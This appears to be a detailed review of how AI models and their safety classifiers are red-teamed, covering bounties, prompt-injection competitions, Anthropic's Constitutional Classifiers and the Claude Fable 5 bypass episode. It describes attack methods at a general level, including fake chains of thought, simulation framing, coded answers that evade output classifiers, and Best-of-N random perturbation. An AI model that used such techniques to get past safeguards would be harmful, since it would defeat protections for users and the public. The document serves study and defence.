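OpenAI runs its biology bounties as temporary campaigns, each for a particular model. Its public safety bounty, opened on 25 March 2026, excludes jailbreaks and focuses on agents. It covers prompt injections that make a user's agent leak private information or do something harmful. It also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways to evade account bans.

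According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, a report must also describe a flaw that OpenAI can fix through clear steps, and researchers may attack only test accounts they own. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* puts the maximum reward at $7,500, less than a third of the top biology prize.

These rules keep the safety bounty similar to an ordinary software bounty. But requiring a clear fix suits prompt injection poorly, because the best remedy may be to retrain the model.

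### Two large competitions

Public competitions started earlier than the bug bounties and involve far more people. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes a competition in which about 2,800 people from more than 50 countries wrote 600,000 prompts. They attacked three models, including the one behind ChatGPT, by inserting text into a developer's instructions for a task such as translation.

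Since then, Gray Swan has run the best-documented competitions. According to Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, two of GCG's inventors, Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, founded the company in 2023. Its platform, the Arena, lets people attack models through a web page and see the replies immediately.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes a month-long competition in March and April 2025. Each target was an agent with simulated tools and a written policy. One agent acted as a medical clerk that could look up patient records, and competitors tried to make it reveal other patients' information, which it was supposed to protect. The organisers hid the models' names and added new scenarios each week. Automated judges first decided whether an attack had worked, and competitors could appeal to human experts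 at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) or its American counterpart.

The second is the late-2025 competition that OpenAI later replicated to test GPT-Red. Dziemian and colleagues ran it and included only indirect injections. Competitors controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or a code comment. In most scenarios they had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of its final answer to the user. A program usually checked the action, and a language model scored the answer.

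| | Agent competition, spring 2025 | Indirect injection competition, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 22 models in 44 scenarios | 13 models in 41 scenarios |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize fund | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Sponsors | UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | UK AISI and several developers |

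Dividing successes by attempts gives 3.4% for the first competition and 3.2% for the second. Zou, Lin and colleagues report a higher overall rate, 12.7%, apparently because they divide by user sessions, which can contain several attempts. By their measure, indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%.

Competitors broke every model in both competitions. In the second, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Competitors broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the main competition's 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

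Real attackers would probably have a harder time than the competitors did. Dziemian and colleagues let competitors read the conversation leading up to the attack and told them exactly which action the agent had to take. They also asked developers to switch off any classifiers that normally screen the models' inputs and outputs.

The attacks cost the sponsors little. The prize funds come to about 10 cents per attempt in the first competition and 15 cents in the second, or $2.80 and $4.60 per successful attempt. Anthropic paid the crowdworkers in its early red-teaming $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation, whether or not their attacks worked. The comparison is rough, since one conversation can contain several attempts and the prize figures leave out the cost of running the models and the website. But a competition doesn't pay for most of the work people put in. Forbes BiH describes one competitor,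 a security engineer at a games company, who started for fun, entered more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000.

### Reusing human attacks as tests

After a competition, the organisers can replay the successful attacks on new models. Zou, Lin and colleagues filtered the successful attacks from their competition with a stricter judge and kept up to five for each combination of model and scenario. They called the resulting 4,700 attacks the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark and replayed them on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, they broke models in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, rising to nearly all scenarios for most models with ten attacks. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, which had not been in the competition. The researchers planned to keep the leaderboard private so that developers could not tune their models to the test.

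Developers also receive attacks directly. After the late-2025 competition, Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. UK AISI and its American counterpart received all the attacks. A company can train on such attacks or save them for testing, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.

A model's score depends on which models the attacks originally worked on. The late-2025 collection has 2,679 attacks, of which 344 had originally worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 on Claude Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues found that those 44 were much more widely effective, with success rates of 44% to 81% on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B had a 0% success rate on Opus 4.5. An average over the whole collection therefore overstates a strong model's robustness, because many of the attacks had only worked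 on weak ones. Attacks on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 make up about 10% of the collection. If OpenAI used a similar mixture, GPT-5.6's perfect record on the human attacks is less impressive than it looks.

Because replayed attacks can't adapt to newer models, Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat the competition with new scenarios and current models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, and Reflection, Beam's developer, used the competition's scenarios to test the model. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week Gray Swan bounty for injections against agents running in the software that real products use. The bounty should show more about the danger to users than a test with the classifiers switched off.

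In May 2026, Gray Swan (2026) said that 11 recent system cards from leading developers cited its work. That December, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public site for its benchmark results and reported more than 23,000 people on the Arena. The company says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes, but it has close ties to the developers it tests. Anthropic proposed the late-2025 competition, Meta helped design the scenarios, and Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

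### What people and automated attackers each supply

People have supplied some of the most useful attack ideas. Zou, Lin and colleagues report that competitors were using fake chains of thought in spring 2025, an attack that GPT-Red also found. Wallace and colleagues write that OpenAI trained GPT-Red's precursors over the six months before their July 2026 paper, so people almost certainly found the attack first.

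Another human-written attack presented the conversation as a simulation and the attacker's text as its controls. With small changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 late-2025 scenarios and on nine models. One person wrote all 63 versions that Dziemian and colleagues found.

Automated attackers can produce far more attacks than people can and revise them whenever the target changes. Wallace and colleagues argue that existing sets of attacks, including those from human red-teamers, are too small for large-scale training, because a model quickly learns their particular patterns and stays vulnerable to others. Gray Swan uses human attacks from the Arena to train an automated attacker, Shade, which Anthropic has used to test Claude. A trick that someone invents in a competition can therefore help train the attacker that a developer uses to test its models.

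It is hard to say whether human or automated attacks are better overall, because direct comparisons rarely use the same standard for both. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran a human competition alongside automated attacks on the same kind of task. A human attack counted only if the agent also finished the user's original task, while an automated attack only had to achieve the attacker's goal. Human attackers may have looked worse partly because of this stricter rule.

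Human and automated attacks are becoming harder to tell apart as competitors get better software. Huntr, a bounty site, banned bots and scripts from a $15,000 contest in 2026 and required people to type every attack by hand. A sponsor that wants human ideas has reason to require this, since it can run automated attacks itself.

### Who takes part, and what earns a reward

One objection is that the competitors are a small and unusual group. Fifty people produced most of the activity in the late-2025 competition, and four of the five most widely successful attack templates each came from a single person. Many people who sign up for such events never start. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) studied a ten-day contest in which 217 of the 504 registrants took part. About 98% of those participants solved the first challenge and 34% solved the last.

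This probably does little harm to the ranking of models. Most models in the late-2025 competition faced between 130 and 160 people, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate. The list of attacks depends more on who takes part. If the person who devised the simulation attack had not entered, the organisers might have missed the most widely effective template in the competition.

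Secrecy is a bigger problem for bounties. Participants in Anthropic's programme may say that it exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to discuss the jailbreaks they find, even after Anthropic has fixed them, or to give details of the classifiers or models. Anthropic may use, share or publish their submissions indefinitely. There is good reason to hide a working biology jailbreak, particularly since attacks often transfer between models, but less reason to hide jailbreaks that Anthropic has fixed and that no longer work on any model. The competitions show that an organiser can publish success rates for named models while withholding most of the attacks.

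Rewards also steer people towards certain findings. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues offered $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge, and Huntr rewarded short prompts too. A short attack is easier to study, but it isn't necessarily more dangerous, and people may spend their time trimming a known trick instead of looking for another. The spring 2025 competition rewarded a wider range of results, with prizes for the total number of breaks, for speed and for breaking a model first.

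OpenAI's biology bounties pay the full $25,000 only for the first universal jailbreak, which must get the model to answer all five questions. A method that gets four answers also exposes a serious weakness, but OpenAI decides whether to give a smaller award for it. Researchers who expect nothing for partial success may not try, or may not report what they find. So an unclaimed prize is weak evidence that a model is safe, unless OpenAI also publishes how many people tried and how far they got.

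## How are the classifiers that guard a model red-teamed?

Anthropic has published how many people attacked its Constitutional Classifiers and how successful they were. These classifiers screen conversations with Claude and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Judging them requires knowing both the share of attacks they stop and the share of ordinary requests they refuse.

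### Turning written rules into training examples

Anthropic first tried training the model itself to resist successful attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that the resistance didn't reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to code. Using a separate classifier also lets Anthropic retrain the defense without changing the model it guards.

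The "constitution" is a list, in plain language, of the kinds of content to allow and to block. For chemical weapons, the allowed side includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and the blocked side includes acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The allowed side is as important as the blocked side, because without it the classifiers would refuse too many harmless questions. Anthropic turns the list into a training set in four steps:

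1. A helpful-only model, which is a model trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, writes requests in every category, followed by harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
2. Software varies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and sometimes by combining several changes.
3. In an automated red-teaming stage, the helpful-only model receives descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks, using the forbidden requests from the first step. For long attacks or attacks over several turns, it writes a template that further calls to the model fill in.
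4. Anthropic adds a pool of harmless requests, so that the classifiers also learn what ordinary use looks like.

The attacker in the third step is a prompted model, so it is closer to DeepMind's first question-writer than to GPT-Red. Ethan Perez, first author of the DeepMind paper, was one of the two advisers on this one. The main difference is that DeepMind used its attacks to find failures, while Anthropic uses its own as labelled examples of what to block. When a new kind of attack appears, Anthropic can add it to the descriptions and generate new training data with the same process.

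### Screening the request and the answer

The first version used two classifiers. The input classifier read the whole request before the model answered, and the output classifier read only the answer. A user could get past the output classifier by agreeing with the model on a code that made the answer unintelligible to anyone who hadn't seen the request, so the input classifier learned to block these attempts as well as forbidden requests.

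The output classifier has to work while the model is still writing, because chat products show an answer as it appears. At each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. A single false alarm therefore costs the user the rest of a harmless answer. To make the training reflect this, Sharma and colleagues gradually changed the estimate from the score at the current token to the highest score so far:

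*p*(*T*) = (1 − *ω*) *σ*(*z*(*T*)) + *ω* max *σ*(*z*(*τ*)), taking the maximum over all tokens *τ* up to *T*.

Here *z* is the classifier's raw score, *σ* converts it to a probability, and *ω* rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Suppose a harmless answer scores 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1 at three successive tokens. With *ω* at 0, training penalises the false alarm only at the second token. With *ω* at 1, the scores become 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7, so training penalises the false alarm at the third token as well. In real use, the false alarm would already have stopped the answer by then.

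### Three tests of the first generation

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a company post with the same title as the paper, reports three tests that differed in their classifiers, attackers and forbidden subjects.

| | Bounty on a prototype | Automated test | Public demo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model guarded | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
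| Forbidden subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Size | 183 active participants, over 3,000 estimated hours | 10,000 synthetic attacks | 339 participants, over 300,000 chats |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Success per attempt fell from 86% to 4.4% | One universal jailbreak |
| Cost of the classifiers | About 44% of ordinary traffic refused | 0.38 percentage points more refusals, 23.7% more computing | No figure given |

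### The bounty on the prototype

Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to the bounty. It counted 183 as active, because they had sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. Participants knew how the system was built and had two months to find one jailbreak that would get Claude to answer all ten questions.

To grade the answers, Anthropic had a helpful-only model answer each question and used its answers to write a checklist of key information. A participant's answer counted if it scored at least half as many points as the helpful-only model's answers scored on average. The reward rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000, so Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total even though nobody answered all ten.

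Of the 113 reports participants submitted, nine answered more than six questions by this standard. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six even with all of their reports combined. The figure of 3,000 hours is cautious. Sharma and colleagues estimated 4,720 hours from usage logs (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), but they calibrated that estimate on self-reported hours, which could make it too high.

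Anthropic traced one report of an apparent universal jailbreak to a software error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. The classifier had worked correctly, so testing it alone would have missed the problem.

In many of the best reports, participants exploited the grader more than the classifiers. Some reworded a question until it was nearly innocent, and others got very long answers that happened to contain items on the grader's checklist. Sharma and colleagues think that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores implied. If so, the prototype was even harder to break than the results suggest. But it refused 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic, too much for any commercial product.

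The researchers later replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts on versions of the system with parts removed. About 16% of prompts succeeded against the helpful-only model and 14% against the ordinary, safety-trained Claude. Adding an input classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The classifiers evidently did far more than safety training to stop these prompts. Even the helpful-only model rarely gave a harmful answer, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions while trying to get them past the safeguards.

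Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks because a non-expert trying to make a weapon would need reliable help with many steps. Sharma and colleagues show this with a simple probability model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, a figure based on their best participant. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They warn that the model is only illustrative. An attacker who fails at one step can rephrase the question and try again, which would raise the odds considerably.

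### Ten thousand synthetic attacks

For the automated test, Anthropic trained classifiers that needed less compute, with a longer list of allowed content. It built the attacks by combining elements of published jailbreaks, techniques from its own red-teaming, and text changes such as translation and ciphers. It then discarded any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model.

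Anthropic had filtered the synthetic attacks to keep those it already knew could produce harmful answers, which helps explain why 86% of them worked on Claude without classifiers, compared with 14% of the bounty participants' prompts. With the classifiers, 4.4% of the synthetic attacks succeeded, and no single transformation of the text got answers to all ten questions.

These percentages may not come from all 10,000 attempts, because Sharma and colleagues say the attacks behind them were held out from training, and their held-out set contains 5,681 attempts. They also chose the blocking thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their own jailbreak dataset, which probably makes the result look slightly better. More importantly, the test had no adaptive attacker. Some of the attacks were designed to get past classifiers, but nobody revised an attack after it failed.

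The 0.38-point rise in refusals amounts to 19 of the 5,000 conversations in the sample, too few to rule out chance. The figure also covers only classifiers for chemical weapons. When Anthropic used the same improved method for all four kinds of weapon, the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%.

### A week of public attacks

The demo was open to anyone from 3 to 10 February 2025. In all, 13,960 people tried it, in more than 800,000 chats. Anthropic counted only the 339 who got past the first question, to measure the system against people with some skill.

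Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four winners, one of them a team of two, did so in the last two days. The team had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic considered another winner's method borderline because it involved feeding the model parts of the last answer, and judged that the other two methods did not meet the contest's criteria for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had promised $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 for the first person to get all eight questions answered. It added prizes for the other two winners, bringing the total to $55,000.

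The demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker might learn only by trying the instructions in the answer. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a product it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them and retrain the classifiers on what it found. But participants had only a week, and a determined attacker would have longer.

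The demo doesn't show that the bounty participants missed an easy jailbreak. The prototype used in the bounty refused nearly half of all ordinary requests, and Anthropic made its classifiers much more permissive before the demo. The demo also had fewer questions, all on one subject.

### Reading both sides of the conversation

Further testing exposed two general weaknesses in the first-generation classifiers. Attackers could split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Anthropic built in response.

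Such attacks can also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science. Two such attacks lowered its score to 49% and 32.3%. An attacker might therefore get past the classifiers but receive wrong instructions. The difference between the two scores still worried the researchers, because it suggested that attackers could find a disguise that reduced the model's capability less.

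They replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the request and then checks the answer against it as the model writes. Coded language that looks innocent in an answer is much easier to recognise next to the request that set up the code. In human red-teaming, the change more than halved the rate at which attackers found serious vulnerabilities, but the safeguards took 50% more compute to run.

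To save money, they added a cheaper classifier that screened every exchange and sent only suspicious ones to the expensive classifier. The cheaper classifier could be oversensitive because a false alarm led to a second check rather than a refusal. It sent about 10% of traffic to the expensive classifier.

The final system replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe. As a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and the probe turns them into a probability of harm:

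*p* = *σ*(*W*ᵀ*ψ* + *b*),

where *ψ* is the list of activations, and *W* and *b* are learned in training. Because the model has to compute the activations anyway, the probe costs almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion to run a separate model with 4 billion parameters. That is roughly 21,000 times fewer.

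Training the probe was harder, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two answers can start with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turn harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate for that paragraph. The researchers instead weighted the error at each token *t* by

*w*(*t*) = exp(*z̄*(*t*)/*τ*) / Σ exp(*z̄*(*s*)/*τ*),

where *z̄*(*t*) is the probe's raw score averaged over the latest 16 tokens, the sum runs over all scored tokens *s*, and *τ* is a constant that they set to 1. A token with a score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can rate the shared opening as harmless at almost no penalty, but a confident false alarm is very costly.

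When the probe flags an exchange, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores it, and the system combines the two raw scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The combination works well because the two tend to make different mistakes. The researchers compared designs on about 7,000 attack exchanges, all from red-teamers whose work was not used in training. Splitting the data by person is stricter than splitting it by attack, since one person's attacks are often variations on a single idea.

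### Did the new system resist attackers better?

Paid red-teamers attacked all four versions, trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it draws out answers at least half as detailed as the unguarded model's on more than five of the questions. In the table, a universal jailbreak meets that standard on all eight. The amount of computation is given relative to the first generation.

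| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Universal jailbreaks found by paid red-teamers | Computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, one in 198,000 queries (about 0.005 per thousand), after an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. A rate based on one vulnerability is very uncertain, though. At the first generation's rate, the same number of queries would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The final system is probably more robust than the first generation, but the data can't show that it is more robust than the two systems in between. The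 four systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards partway through.

Bounty participants found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result therefore reflects only what its participants could do in the time they spent. The paper reports no comparable finding for the final system.

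Anthropic's public summary of the work mentions one universal jailbreak against the first generation, found in a bug bounty. Participants in the bounty on the prototype found none. The paper reports four against the version it tested, which took an average of 27 hours each to find. The summary also claims an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% came from the small sample used to test the chemical-weapons classifiers. In the paper's own comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and both intermediate systems refused less often than the final one.

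The reduction in computing power is much clearer. The final system needs about a fortieth of what the exchange classifier uses, and Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, which is low enough for a company to screen every conversation. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the system would have refused about one in 110 of those.

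### Testing Claude Fable 5 before release

Anthropic extended the approach to hacking when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. According to the *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Fable 5 has additional classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and work on building rival frontier models. When one triggers, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

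In Anthropic's internal automated red-teaming, an attacker had up to 400 turns to complete an offensive hacking task. If the classifiers blocked it, the attacker could go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. SC Media reports a success rate of 5.4% against Fable 5, apparently per task, and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic cautioned that most of the tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server, and said it had seen no successful jailbreaks on more complex and realistic tasks.

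An outside bounty produced about 100,000 attempts in an estimated 1,000 hours, about half as many attempts as in the tests of the final weapons classifiers. Participants found two jailbreaks that worked for particular tasks but no universal one. According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI and private companies had also tested Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak. The system card concluded that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

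Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block some probably harmless requests that were close to dangerous ones, because many hacking skills are useful to both attackers and defenders. It calls this range of requests the safety margin and made it wider than for any earlier model. At launch, SecurityWeek reported Anthropic's early estimate that at least 95% of sessions never triggered a switch to the older model, which means that up to 5% did. By comparison, the weapons classifiers would have refused 0.05% of queries, although a session can contain many queries.

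### The bypass that Amazon reported

Soon after the release, the US government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing a Wall Street Journal story, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted the Treasury secretary. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and hosts its models.

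On 12 June, three days after the release, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains that Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals everywhere, including those it employed. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic called the bypass minor. In its statement that day, it said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models had the same capability. It then tested the claim about other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the exploit demonstration.

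These tests are good evidence that the Amazon researchers hadn't obtained anything that required Fable 5. They aren't conclusive, because reproducing a known finding is easier than making it for the first time, and Anthropic doesn't say in its post how much guidance it gave the other models. Anthropic also ran the tests itself, while it was trying to get its product back on sale.

The exploit code is harder to dismiss as part of the safety margin. Anthropic's own list of what Fable 5 should block, published after the model's return, includes exploit development among the high-risk uses, so by that list a safeguard failed. Anthropic's reply is that the failure gave attackers nothing new. Both points can be true, and the dispute was largely about which one should decide whether a model stays on the market. A government may also worry that the same technique could unlock more dangerous abilities.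 Anthropic said the technique had exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos.

Some outsiders thought the order was excessive. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, criticised the government for announcing it after business hours on a Friday and for applying it even to Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, complained that a restriction aimed at foreigners had cut off every customer, and that buying the model through several cloud companies would not have protected a business from the cutoff.

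The pre-launch results may all have been correct. Testers had looked mainly for universal jailbreaks and found none, and Anthropic said at the end of June that it still knew of none. The government acted on a narrow bypass, and the bounty had already shown that such bypasses existed. Testers had measured how hard it was to break the safeguards completely, but nobody had agreed in advance how serious a partial break would have to be to warrant withdrawing the model.

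### The new classifier

Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on a fix, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 was available again the next day. According to InfoCom, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve the model.

The fix was a retrained classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the specific technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the company says, the model may give information too general to help an attacker. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

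The 99% applies only to that one technique. Anthropic didn't publish the number of trials, or a success rate for attackers who could adapt to the new classifier. It also acknowledged that the classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more. Without that figure, outsiders can't judge how much of the improvement came from recognising the technique and how much from blocking more code-related requests in general.

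Even before the repair, users had complained about over-refusal. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz called the original safeguards overeager and said they fired on around 5% of ordinary queries. He still thought Anthropic had made a reasonable choice, because the realistic alternative was to have Opus answer everything. That argument works as long as the weaker model answers the blocked requests well enough.

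Anthropic later narrowed what it blocks. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, the model's safeguards allow it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The Amazon researchers whose bypass took Fable 5 off the market in June had mostly got it to find vulnerabilities. Much of what they did may have become permitted use within a few months.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

After the suspension, Anthropic published a first draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), the common severity scale it is developing with other companies. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one before.

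Anthropic scores each jailbreak on capability gain, breadth, ease of use and ease of discovery, then adds up the scores. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores. A technique scores zero for breadth if it works on only one vulnerability, and zero for ease of discovery if a trusted researcher has kept it secret or if it takes months of specialist work to find.

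The total sets a minimum rating. Reviewers can raise the rating if, for example, there is no quick fix or the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another. They can't lower it, so a company can't use this step to play down a serious finding. But the company still assigns the four scores, so it could reach a low rating by giving the capability gain too low a score.

The draft uses Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from 2021, to show that the same model behavior can be rated differently depending on when it happens. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it would have been serious, but the capability gain would be zero today because every security scanner can detect it.

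By the same reasoning, if Anthropic's tests of the Amazon bypass are right, the bypass added no capability and would rate CJS-0. A shared scale might then have given the government a reason to wait, provided it trusted the tests. Because the scale compares jailbreaks with other tools, if one developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models rate as less severe, even though attackers as a whole can do more.

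## What does running more attacks show?

Developers can scale up red-teaming by making more attempts, letting the attacker reason and query the target for longer before it commits to an attack, or training the attacker for longer. All three usually raise the success rate. More attempts mostly show how often an existing method succeeds by chance, while more reasoning and training can change which attacks the attacker tries.

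### The chance of at least one success

If each of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

GPT-5.6 failed against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance reaches 50% at about 1,390 attempts and 95% at about 6,000.

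Real attempts aren't independent and don't all have the same chance of success, and an average can hide large differences between them. Imagine 1,000 prompts, of which 999 never work and one works half the time. The average success rate is still 0.05%. An attacker who sends each prompt once has a 50% chance of success, compared with the formula's 39%. An attacker who picks one prompt at random and sends it 1,000 times has only about a 0.1% chance, because that prompt almost certainly never works. An attacker who uses each failure to improve the next attempt may do better than either.

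Repeating an attack sometimes adds nothing. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that repetition helps only if the attack changes at random each time, or if the target or its defence behaves randomly. Otherwise 1,000 attempts reveal no more than one. The paper recommends dividing the number of different replies to each request by the number of attempts. In its main experiments the median ratio was 0.97 or higher, so nearly every attempt drew a new reply. This check catches only identical replies, because a target can word the same refusal in 1,000 different ways.

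### Repeating a request with random changes

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested how well repeated attempts work without learning from earlier ones. Their program randomly changes the spelling and capitalisation of a harmful request, sends it to the target, and repeats this until the target gives a harmful answer or the attempts run out. It needs only black-box access.

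"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" tested 159 requests from HarmBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of them when asked once in plain words, to 41% within 100 altered attempts, and to 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89% within 10,000. Running 100 attempts on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on about half of the requests. These models are long out of date, but the results are still useful because they show how much the success rate can rise with more attempts.

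If all 159 requests had been equally hard, a success rate of 41% after 100 attempts would have grown to over 99% after 1,000. Claude's rate was still only 78% after 10,000, so some requests must have been far harder than others. Hughes and colleagues fitted the results with a power law,

−log(ASR) = *aN*^(−*b*),

where *N* is the number of attempts per request, ASR is the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeded, and *a* and *b* vary by model. A curve of this shape through the two Claude figures gives about 62% after 1,000 attempts and 88% after 100,000. The last tenfold increase in cost would therefore add about ten percentage points.

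The researchers also fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the result after 10,000. For text, the predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average and tended to be too low for the most vulnerable models.

Hughes and colleagues checked every flagged reply by hand to remove the judge's false positives, but they counted incomplete answers as successes if the information was relevant. When they sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about 20% of the time, so success depended largely on chance.

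One would expect a power law from averaging over requests of different difficulty. Suppose the number of requests with a very low success probability *p* per attempt is proportional to *p*^(*α*−1), where *α* is a constant. The share of requests still unbroken after *N* attempts then falls roughly as *N*^(−*α*), because attacks break the easy requests early and take much longer to break the hard ones.

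*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the success rate follows a clean power law. Halder and colleagues had reported that the power law gives way to exponential growth at large *N*, but *Escaping Alignment* suggests this may simply reflect the limited size of the datasets. Any set of 159 requests has a hardest one, and once attackers have made enough attempts to break it, no harder requests remain to slow the curve. A developer who fits a curve to a small benchmark may therefore be measuring its few hardest requests, which needn't resemble the hard requests that real attackers care about.

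### Forecasting failures too rare to see in testing

Before release, developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while users of a popular model send billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, tried to address this difference in scale in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

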